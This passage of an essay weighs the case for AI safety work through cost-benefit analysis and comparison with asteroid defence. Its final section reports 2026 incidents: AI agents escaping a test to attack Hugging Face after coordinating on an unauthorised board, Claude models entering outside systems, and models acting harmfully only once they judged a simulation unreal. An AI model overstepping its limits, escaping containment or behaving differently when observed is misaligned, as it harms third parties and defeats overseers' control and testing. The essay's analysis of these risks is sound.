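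4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and each year of delay reduces its value by 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

The programme's benefit exceeds its $400 billion cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if only the benefits to them are counted. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider better (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about 20 times the cost.

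The result depends heavily on how much the programme reduces the risk. On the cautious assumptions, it must lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. Shulman and Thornley support their estimate of the reduction by asking readers to imagine many worlds that match our evidence about our own. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. The thought experiment clarifies their claim but gives little evidence for it.

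The evidence is better for pandemics than for AI, because pandemics have happened before, while AI has never caused a catastrophe from which anyone could estimate a frequency. One estimate puts the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If pandemics of that size happen about once a century, measures that cut their yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year.

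### What remains if AI is not an existential risk

The nuclear and AI estimates measure different things. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% in the next century, so nearly all of the 5% comes from wars that humanity would recover from. Shulman and Thornley cite research suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a famine that kills billions. Some scientists doubt this. Shulman thinks such a famine is less likely than one of the cited estimates, but he and Thornley still expect deaths in the billions. Nuclear war of this kind is a clear example of a non-existential risk that deserves priority because of the people it could kill.

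However, the 10% for AI is Ord's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, which he reached by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance that such AI would lead to one. Some of those catastrophes might not kill 5 billion people, since Ord's definition includes an inescapable dystopia. Setting AI's existential risk to zero removes the whole 10% and lowers the combined risk from 17% to about 8% per century. The remaining risk comes entirely from nuclear war and pandemics.

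So the calculation supports the first premise, but it does not show that AI is dangerous if it is not an existential risk. That would take a separate estimate of lesser AI catastrophes. Even without one, we can work out how effective the work would have to be. Suppose the worst AI could do is kill 1% of Americans, or 3.3 million people. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, preventing this for certain would be worth about $11.7 trillion, so spending $10 billion on AI safety would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the disaster by about 1 in 1,200. If that chance was 1% within the decade, the work would have to remove about a twelfth of the risk.

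With the current figure of $14.2 million per life and a 3% discount rate, reducing the probability of the disaster by about 1 in 3,500 would be enough to justify spending $10 billion. These conditions are modest but not trivial. If the disaster had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, even a programme that removed the risk completely would not justify that cost.

### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

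Shulman and Thornley prefer this case to the longtermist one partly because many people do not think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. They also think the longtermist argument implies too much. If the loss would be overwhelming, a government should accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in existential risk.

A government guided by the longtermist argument might pay researchers large salaries to abandon any technology that posed even a very small risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents would spend their lives cut off from the world, training to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would reject this policy, so democratic governments cannot use the longtermist argument as their guide.

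They also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because many of the best ways to reduce existential risk also save enough lives now to justify their cost. Further spending would achieve less. Suppose that a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the overall risk is 1%. Making research safer might halve the chance of spread, and monitoring wastewater might halve the chance that the spread ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the second would remove only another quarter of a point.

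This reasoning is more convincing for pathogens than for AI. Shulman and Thornley allow $10 billion for AI research and governance, but if the most effective way to reduce the risk were to slow AI development for years, a cost-benefit analysis would have to include the harm of delaying AI's medical and economic benefits. The slowdown might fail that test and still be the measure longtermists most wanted.

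Some projects, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild, do almost nothing for people alive today. For these, Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments count what citizens would pay out of moral concern for the future. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and still respect its citizens' wishes.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

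In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of national income people should give up to make AI safer. He starts with COVID-19, and estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk, so Jones suggests that a similar effort could be justified.

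His model has a typical person with income *y*, who spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. The chance that AI kills everyone is δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

where *u* is the benefit of consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life and β discounts it for delay. At the best level of spending, another dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if the person consumed it:

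*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

If we multiply both sides by *x* and divide by *u*′(*c*) × *c*, the left side becomes *x*/*c*. With *s* for the share of income spent on safety, this is the same as *s*/(1 − *s*), so

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × β*V*/(*u*′(*c*)*c*)

The three terms on the right are the effectiveness of spending, the risk and the value of life. Effectiveness, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is divided by yearly consumption, so a value of $10 million becomes about 180, because the average American consumed $56,000 in 2023. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, Jones gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

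The model is about extinction, but its main case gives no weight to future generations, so δ is a person's risk of being killed. A sceptic could use the same equation for a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity.

In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. He assumes that half of that risk cannot be removed and that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest, lowering the total to 0.75%. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk reduces the optimal share to 8.3%. If people also care about one future generation the size of today's population, the share rises to 29.5%.

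Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he varied the risk between 0% and 2%, the value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and the share of the risk that spending could eliminate between 0% and 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and only about 13% of runs gave zero.

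Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. In Jones's model, this happens if the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective as he assumes. Someone who thinks AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them could therefore accept the model and conclude that spending nothing is best.

Jones's published chapter keeps the main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In January 2026, he told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

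### A problem with Jones's figures

In the baseline result, the spending costs more than the benefit that is supposed to justify it. Jones puts GDP per person at about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In return, the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

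The equations seem to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. The model treats the ten years as a single period but measures the value of life in years of consumption. Jones reduces that value from 180 to about 120 years of consumption to allow for ageing and delay. Measured in ten-year periods, it should be about 12. With that correction, the recommended spending in the baseline is zero.

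Large spending can still be justified at higher levels of risk. If the risk is 5%, the lower of the median estimates Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, optimal spending under the corrected equation is about 8% of GDP a year. If the risk is 1%, some spending is optimal only if spending a full year's GDP would eliminate more than about 80% of the removable risk. The simulations use the same equations, so after correction, optimal spending would be zero in many more than a third of the runs.

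Jones's simpler argument still holds. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. For a 1% risk, that means removing about a twelfth of it. Whether this is realistic depends on how much the money reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley assume more than 20 times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones does in his baseline, although their programme covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Neither paper has good evidence for its figure. We can use the value of a statistical life to estimate what a reduction in risk is worth, but the case for any particular budget depends on the fourth premise, that the available work reduces the danger.

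### How far to trust the method

The risk estimates are a weak point. Lashkari's slides responding to Jones, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, list several biases that may affect surveys of AI experts, including overconfidence and the way questions are framed. Shulman and Thornley concede that machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. They reply that their conclusion only requires the risks to exceed some low value. That is a fair defence of their programme as a whole, which is mostly about pandemics, but it helps less with AI, because a sceptic may think the true risk is a hundred times smaller than the experts estimate.

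It is also unclear whether a price for small risks applies to mass death. The EPA applies its figure to risk reductions of up to about 1 in 1,000 per year. A 1% risk spread over a decade is at the top of that range, so the size of each person's risk is not the main difficulty. Size would be a problem for a risk of 10% or 20%, because people cannot pay several times their income, however much they value their lives.

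The greater difficulty is that everyone might die together, whereas workers who accept higher pay for a dangerous job show how much they value their own safety when their families and countries will carry on. Lashkari asks whether extinction is equivalent to the deaths of all individuals, and one could ask the same about the death of a tenth of humanity. The EPA said in its 2024 guidelines that the value placed on reducing a risk of death should ideally fit the type of risk and the people exposed to it, but that analysts usually have to borrow existing estimates. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the value should be higher for catastrophes than for traffic accidents, because death from famine or an engineered disease would be more unpleasant. They compare such deaths with deaths from cancer, for which the EPA and the British Treasury have recommended higher values.

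The method also leaves out harms that do not kill anyone. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the purpose people find in work. An AI-assisted dictatorship that killed few people would count for almost nothing in a calculation based on deaths, although most of its subjects would pay a lot to end it. Leaving out such losses, which economists could estimate separately, makes non-existential harm from AI look less serious than it is.

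Governments may not follow cost-benefit analysis even when it favours action. Shulman and Thornley describe it as a standard tool of American regulation and hope to extend it to catastrophes. But in January 2026 the EPA decided to stop putting a money value on lives saved when it sets clean air rules for fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's system for valuing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that the decision would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulation. The decision makes cost-benefit analysis a less dependable way to persuade the US government, though it does not show that the lives are worth less.

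Each country also has a reason to leave the cost to others. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, lowering the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans, so a measure that did this for $1 trillion would cost more than it is worth to them. Yet it would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, only about 180,000 of them American. A group of countries could gain by sharing the cost, but each would gain more if the others paid. Chevalier (2025) raises the same problem in *Existential AI risk*, her reply to Jones. AI companies face similar incentives. Gilson quotes Jones's account, in which each company keeps racing because it reasons that slowing down alone would not stop the others and that it might be safer than they are.

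## Asteroid impact: what happens if nothing is done

The argument's third premise is that the danger persists if nothing is done. This is false for an asteroid that is going to miss, but true for asteroids in general, because one will eventually hit. The comparison with AI can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether it is with one asteroid or with asteroids in general.

### How often asteroids hit and how many people they could kill

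Small asteroids are far more common than large ones. The US National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023) estimates that over 230,000 objects at least 50 metres across come close to Earth's orbit, of which up to 25,000 are larger than 140 metres and up to 1,000 are larger than a kilometre.

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, estimated how often asteroids larger than about 140 metres hit Earth by simulating the paths of 5 million of them over 150 years. Three hit Earth, a chance of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. With roughly 22,800 real asteroids of that size, this gives one impact about every 11,000 years. Three hits are a small sample, and two other recent estimates listed in the paper imply one impact every 25,000 years.

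If the same impact rate per asteroid holds for smaller objects, one at least 50 metres across hits about every 1,100 years. Ord's *The Precipice* puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across at 1 in 6,000 in an average century. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) cites an estimate of 1 in 100 million per year for an asteroid 10 km across, about the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs.

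| Size | Average time between impacts | What an impact could do | Share already found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m or more | about 1,100 years | destroy a city | under 8% |
| 140 m or more | 11,000 to 25,000 years | devastate a region | about 42% |
| 1 to 10 km | about 600,000 years | disrupt the climate worldwide | about 95% |
| About 10 km | about 100 million years | cause a mass extinction | over 99% |

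The death toll depends on an asteroid's size and where it lands. In 1908 an object perhaps 30 to 50 metres across exploded over Siberia and damaged more than 2,000 square kilometres of forest. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) estimates that the same explosion over New York might have killed hundreds of thousands of people. An asteroid 140 to 200 metres across might kill nobody if it fell in the ocean. With objects larger than a kilometre or two, the main danger is their effect on the climate. *The Danger from Asteroid Impact*, a page by the asteroid survey ATLAS, describes an "asteroid winter" of several years, in which failed harvests and other after-effects are a hundred times deadlier than the impact.

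Estimates of the expected deaths per year rest on rough guesses about how many people each impact would kill. If asteroids of at least 50 metres kill 10,000 people per impact on average, the expected toll is about 9 deaths a year. An asteroid between 1 and 10 km across hits once every 600,000 years on average. If it killed a quarter of humanity, the expected toll would be over 3,000 deaths a year. Impacts by 10 km asteroids are so rare that they would add only 80 deaths a year, even if one would kill everyone. On these assumptions, nearly all the expected deaths come from disasters that humanity would probably survive.

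### One asteroid: 2024 YR4

More observation will usually settle whether a particular asteroid is on course to hit Earth. The best recent example is 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024. Monitoring centres soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032.

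The estimated probability passed 1% in late January 2025 and peaked on 18 February, when NASA, the US space agency, put it at 3.1% and the European Space Agency (ESA) put it at 2.8%. A NASA expert told Scientific American that 3.1% was the highest ever for an asteroid of that size or larger. On 19 February, observations with one of the world's largest telescopes halved the estimate. Within a week, although nothing had happened to the asteroid, ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gave a figure of 0.001%, and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gave 0.004%.

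As ESA explains, the estimated probability of impact often rises before it drops sharply. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, and that Earth, which is nearly 13,000 km wide, is somewhere on that line. If every point is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1.3%. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. Further observations shorten the line to 200,000 km, and if Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero.

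Once asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer threatened Earth, NASA put its chance of hitting the Moon in 2032 at 4.3%. The asteroid had become too faint for telescopes on the ground to see again until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these observations reduced the uncertainty in its predicted position from about 23,000 km to 720 km. The nearest path that would hit the Moon is about 20,000 km from the new prediction, which rules out an impact. The paper also rules out any impact with Earth in the next 100 years.

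In a similar alarm in 2004, astronomers briefly estimated an almost 3% chance that the asteroid Apophis, about 375 metres across, would hit Earth in 2029. They ruled out that impact within days, after finding the asteroid in archived observations from three months before its discovery.

Suppose an impact by 2024 YR4 would have killed 100,000 people. When the estimated probability of impact peaked at about 3.1%, the expected death toll was about 3,100. A week later, ESA's estimate was 0.001%, which made the expected toll one. The asteroid was always going to miss Earth, so a mission to deflect it would have saved nobody, and doing nothing did no harm.

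A space agency could not have known this on 18 February. Its best option was to keep observing, because that cost little and the possible impact was almost eight years away. But waiting is not always safe. The National Research Council points out that a deflection mission probably needs years of warning, and that predictions made so early may still be poor. An agency might therefore have to launch while an impact was still unlikely.

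If a space agency deflected 100 asteroids that each had a 3% chance of hitting Earth, about 97 of the missions would be unnecessary. At $324.5 million each, the cost of NASA's 2022 deflection test, the 100 missions would cost about $32 billion. If the three necessary missions each saved 100,000 people, that would be about $108,000 per life saved, far below the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. Evacuation might save most of those people for less, so these figures don't justify a mission for every alarm. But a sensible policy can include many missions that turn out to have been unnecessary.

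### Asteroids as a class

The danger from asteroids as a class remains after one of them misses. It is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as we stay in a given condition. Here the condition is living on a planet whose orbit other objects cross. At the rate Nugent and colleagues calculate, the chance of at least one impact by an asteroid larger than 140 metres is about 0.65% in a lifetime of 71 years and 60% in 10,000 years. They point out that an impact in one's lifetime is therefore more likely than being struck by lightning. However, they compare an impact anywhere on Earth with lightning striking one particular person, so the comparison is a poor guide to anyone's own risk of death.

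Some people have used the natural danger from asteroids as a benchmark for dangers that humans create. Kent discusses an "asteroid test" that scientists considered when they debated whether particle collider experiments might destroy Earth. An experiment would pass if its chance of causing extinction was smaller than the chance that a natural asteroid impact would do so, which Kent puts at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. He rejects the test, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes. He adds that the asteroid danger is itself avoidable, so it is not a minimum level of risk that we have to accept.

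Surveys lower the estimated risk of an impact, although they don't change any asteroid's path. Astronomers can calculate the paths of the asteroids they have found, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about those they haven't found. According to the National Research Council, they had found nearly 85% of the objects larger than a kilometre by 2010, and none of these threatened Earth within the next century. The share found is now about 95%. This is why Ord puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across at 1 in 6,000 for an average century but only 1 in 120,000 for the next one.

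The same adjustment would reduce the expected toll from these asteroids from over 3,000 deaths a year to about 170. Published estimates for asteroids of all sizes are similar. Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, expected a long-run average of about 150 deaths a year once surveys had ruled out 90% of the most dangerous objects. GiveWell reports that the National Research Council's 2010 estimate was 91 deaths a year. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* attributes that figure to the asteroid researcher Alan Harris and contrasts it with the World Health Organization's estimate of 150,000 deaths a year from climate change.

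A survey saves lives only when it finds an object on course to hit Earth, early enough for someone to deflect it or evacuate the area. The fall from 150 to 91 therefore does not mean that surveys saved 59 people a year. If no large asteroid was going to hit this century, nobody would have died from one even without the surveys. Otherwise, a survey's benefit is information, which can still be valuable if it prevents a needless mission or lets governments spend the money on something else.

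New information can also raise the estimate. Harris argues that objects tens of metres across are more dangerous than earlier assessments indicated. One that explodes in the atmosphere typically delivers more of its energy to the ground than a nuclear explosion of the same size, and such objects may also arrive more often than researchers thought. He thinks only surveys aimed at small asteroids can determine how many there are.

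### Finding and deflecting asteroids

In 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid about 150 metres across, which orbits a larger one. The collision changed the asteroid's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and its orbital period by 33 minutes. No one had previously shown that a spacecraft could shift an asteroid.

A change of 2.6 millimetres per second moves an asteroid by about 80 km in a year, if we ignore how the push alters its orbit around the Sun. Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so a mission like DART would need years or decades of warning. A single spacecraft would also hardly move the largest asteroids, since one 10 km across has about 300,000 times the volume of DART's target. DART therefore tested a defence against regional disasters much more than one against extinction.

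Universe Today's *Here's How NASA is Planning to Protect Earth From Asteroids and Comets* quotes NASA's planetary defence officer, Lindley Johnson, who called asteroid impact the only natural disaster that humanity now has the technology to prevent completely. At most, this is true of asteroids that someone finds in time. In 2013 an undetected asteroid the size of a house exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,600 people.

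In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres by 2020, but by 2023 it had found fewer than half. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to speed up the search. According to the 2023 US strategy, it was expected to launch by 2028, and de Wit and colleagues still listed it as an upcoming mission in May 2026.

Better surveys will probably cause more alarms like the one over 2024 YR4. Small asteroids are bright enough to discover only when they are close, and they soon fade from view. De Wit and colleagues warn that astronomers may find such objects faster than they can work out where they are going. For 2024 YR4, observations with the Webb telescope showed where it was going two years before any telescope on the ground could have.

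Work on asteroids can prevent lesser harms as well as extinction, just as work on AI might. An asteroid like 2024 YR4 could destroy a city but could not threaten humanity's survival. Astronomers have ruled out nearly all the extinction risk from asteroids for the next century, and they could almost stop searching if that were their only reason to search. They continue because smaller objects are still dangerous. Planetary defence is therefore an example of work that has kept much of its value after the existential risk it addressed turned out to be tiny.

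Searching for large asteroids has only partly helped astronomers find small ones. The telescopes that searched for kilometre-sized objects also detected many smaller ones, according to the National Research Council. But astronomers have found fewer than 8% of the objects that could destroy a city, and finding most of the others will take instruments designed for the purpose.

Deflecting an object that would have missed Earth is a waste, but the search that could have identified it as harmless was worth doing, because nobody knew beforehand what it would find. The National Research Council compares surveys and research on deflection to fire insurance, which most homeowners buy without expecting a fire. Unlike insurance, which compensates for damage, spending on planetary defence goes towards preventing it.

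### How much the United States spends on asteroids

In her reply to Jones, Chevalier asks whether governments have ever spent as much on a threat of this kind as his model implies they should spend on AI. Asteroids are a useful test because, as with AI, a country that reduces the danger cannot keep the benefit for itself. She calculates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025.

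She estimates that each year there is a 1 in 20,000 chance of an impact that causes mass casualties in one area, and a 1 in 700,000 chance of one that might cause civilisation to collapse. The United States covers about 2% of Earth's surface, so she adds 2% of the first probability to the whole of the second. This gives a 2.4 in a million annual risk of an impact that is fatal to the country or a substantial part of it. She then guesses that planetary defence has permanently halved that risk.

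Over ten years the reduction is 1.2 in 100,000, or about 4,100 expected lives saved among 340 million Americans. At a generous cost estimate of $3 billion, that is about $0.75 million per life. Chevalier's benchmark, taken from Jones, is $7.5 million per life, ten times as much. She concludes that spending on asteroids is probably too low by the government's own standards, and that spending on AI at the level Jones proposes would require far more political will than asteroids have ever attracted.

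Some of her assumptions exaggerate the number of lives saved. She counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. Without those impacts, the expected number of lives saved falls to about 2,400, and the implied value rises to $1.2 million per life, which is still well below the benchmark.

A larger problem is that 1 in 700,000 appears to be a long-run average that does not account for what surveys have found. Astronomers had located most of the kilometre-sized asteroids by 2010, before the spending she counts began, so that spending could not have halved the risk from them. The National Research Council's estimate is 91 expected deaths a year worldwide, of which about four would be American. Halving that toll for ten years would save about 20 Americans, at $150 million each. Worldwide, it would save about 455 people at $6.6 million each, close to the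 benchmark.

The benefits will last longer than ten years, since known orbits and the experience from DART will stay useful. These figures therefore understate the value of the spending. Even so, it is far from clear that the United States spends too little on asteroids, at least judging by its own citizens' safety.

Chevalier offers several explanations for why spending is low. One is that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths it would involve. Another is that they may care a great deal about preventing it but find very small probabilities hard to judge, and so put little pressure on their governments. She cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it at all. This seems to fit the second explanation better, though people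 can call something a priority in a survey without having to give up anything for it.

Countries can also leave the work to others. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and that other countries spend almost nothing. The revised calculation suggests a simpler explanation for low spending, which is that surveys have already removed most of the danger from large asteroids and the remaining danger does not justify a much larger budget.

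That explanation would not apply to AI, where nobody has a survey that could rule out most of the danger. Chevalier expects the public to find AI risk even harder to judge, because its probability is subjective. She also notes that the technology for preventing asteroid impacts is better and more clearly defined than anything available for AI. When she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had maintained planetary defence spending in the 2026 budgets but reduced spending on AI risk.

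## How the danger from AI differs from an asteroid

Two premises of the argument are that AI may well cause serious harm even if it is not existential, and that the danger persists if nothing is done. Both would fail if AI were like an asteroid that is going to miss. But AI differs from an asteroid in several ways, some of which favour work on AI risk and at least one of which counts against it.

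### Whether the danger passes

Asteroids as a class pose a state risk, which grows with time. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from changing from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

To see how a state risk accumulates, let *r* be the chance of a disaster in any one year. The chance of getting through that year safely is 1 − *r*. If *r* stays the same and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *t* years in a row is (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, so the chance of at least one disaster is

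1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>

An asteroid at least 50 metres across hits Earth about every 1,100 years, so the annual chance of an impact, *r*, is about 0.09%. The chance rises to 0.9% within ten years, 8.7% within a century and 60% within a thousand years. The longer we wait to build a defence, the more likely an asteroid is to hit before it is ready.

A step risk does not grow in this way. Suppose, for illustration, that the first superhuman AI has a 5% chance of taking over the world. The chance is 5% whether companies build it in 2030 or 2050, unless people use the extra twenty years to make it safer. According to the EA Forum entry, there is therefore no general presumption for or against delaying a step. Work to reduce a step risk also has to happen before the step is taken.

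If the doubters are right about takeover, this step is like an asteroid that will miss. But AI's lesser harms do not depend on a single step. Once capable AI is widely available, criminals and armies can misuse it in any year, so someone who dismisses takeover but accepts this danger still faces a state risk. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people were 0.5%, the chance of at least one would be 14% over 30 years and 39% over a century.

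Forecasters seem to expect something similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports predictions by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts). The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. These medians imply a chance of roughly 4% a year both before and after 2035, as one would expect of a state risk. But the event could be far smaller than a catastrophe, since a single plane crash can kill more than 50 people.

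The yearly chance can also change. If the 0.5% in the example halved every five years as defences improved, the total chance of an attack over all future years would be no more than about 5%. The third premise therefore depends on whether the danger would shrink like this without deliberate work.

### A danger that people create and respond to

*Stable and Unstable Risks*, an online essay, treats the chance of a killer asteroid as roughly the same every year, whereas the chance of nuclear war was zero before nuclear weapons existed and high during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A commenter objected that the estimated chance of an asteroid impact also jumps when astronomers detect one on its way. The estimate did jump for 2024 YR4, but the asteroid's path stayed the same. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the danger itself rose and fell with the decisions of Kennedy and Khrushchev.

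The danger from AI, like the danger from nuclear war, depends on what people do, so a forecast of AI risk is partly a forecast of how people will respond to it. Some members of the 2026 panel doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller warning events to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

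Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% because she expects a large safety effort, and would put it at 6% without one. If governments read her forecast and cancel the effort, the risk rises to 6%. An astronomer's forecast can't change the risk in this way, because an asteroid that is going to miss Earth will miss whatever people do. A low forecast of AI risk therefore does not show that safety work is unnecessary, unless the forecast assumes that the work won't be done.

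MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which people can revise their answers after seeing how others replied. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk under two scenarios for 2025 to 2030: one in which companies and governments carry on as they are, and one in which they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In the first, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In the second, five were still above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

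These answers suggest that the danger does not pass by itself and that work reduces it, but the numbers look too high. If the 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at only about 15%. The risks in the MIT survey overlap, and its experts could also count harms such as the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic, but these differences probably do not explain the whole gap.

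Another argument is that technologies have historically become safer as people used them. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, gives the examples of planes, cars, elevators and anaesthesia. In each case, widespread use revealed problems that engineers then fixed. He thinks AI is following the same pattern and that a pause in development would mostly interrupt this learning.

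His examples are good evidence against relying on pauses, but weaker evidence that safety comes without deliberate work. Flying became safer because investigators studied crashes and regulators made airlines act on the findings. Learning from crashes was also tolerable because each one killed at most a few hundred people. That approach would be a poor one for AI if the first serious failure of a system could kill a million.

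Several incidents in 2026 showed both the danger from AI and how people can learn from it. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their inquiry for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which included six days in total at OpenAI's offices. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI did not learn of the breach for about a week.

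Anthropic (2026) described four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The models were told in their instructions they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic judged the incidents serious and the models reckless, although it found no sign that they had hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the assigned task.

The harm was tiny compared with a catastrophe, and both companies had switched off safeguards that they use in their public products. But AI systems did break into real companies, although nobody had asked them to and none was a superintelligence. This slightly supports the second premise. The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Both companies tightened their monitoring and isolation afterwards, as we would expect from Barnett's argument, but it took outside investigators and a good deal of deliberate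 safety work to establish what had gone wrong.

An asteroid moves the same way whether or not anyone is observing it, so an orbit calculation can settle whether it will hit Earth. No observation can settle the danger from AI in this way, because a model may behave differently in a test than in the real world. Anthropic faced this problem when it rebuilt one of the incidents as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic could not be sure how they would behave in the real world.

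In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. They spent eight weeks looking for questions, mostly answerable by 2030, whose answers would bring their views closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. By contrast, a week of observations almost settled whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth.

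Without a decisive test for the danger from AI, a government cannot safely postpone work on it until someone proves the danger real, as it often can with an asteroid. For the same reason, if the danger is not real, people could spend money on this work for decades without any clear sign that they should stop.

### Catastrophe short of extinction

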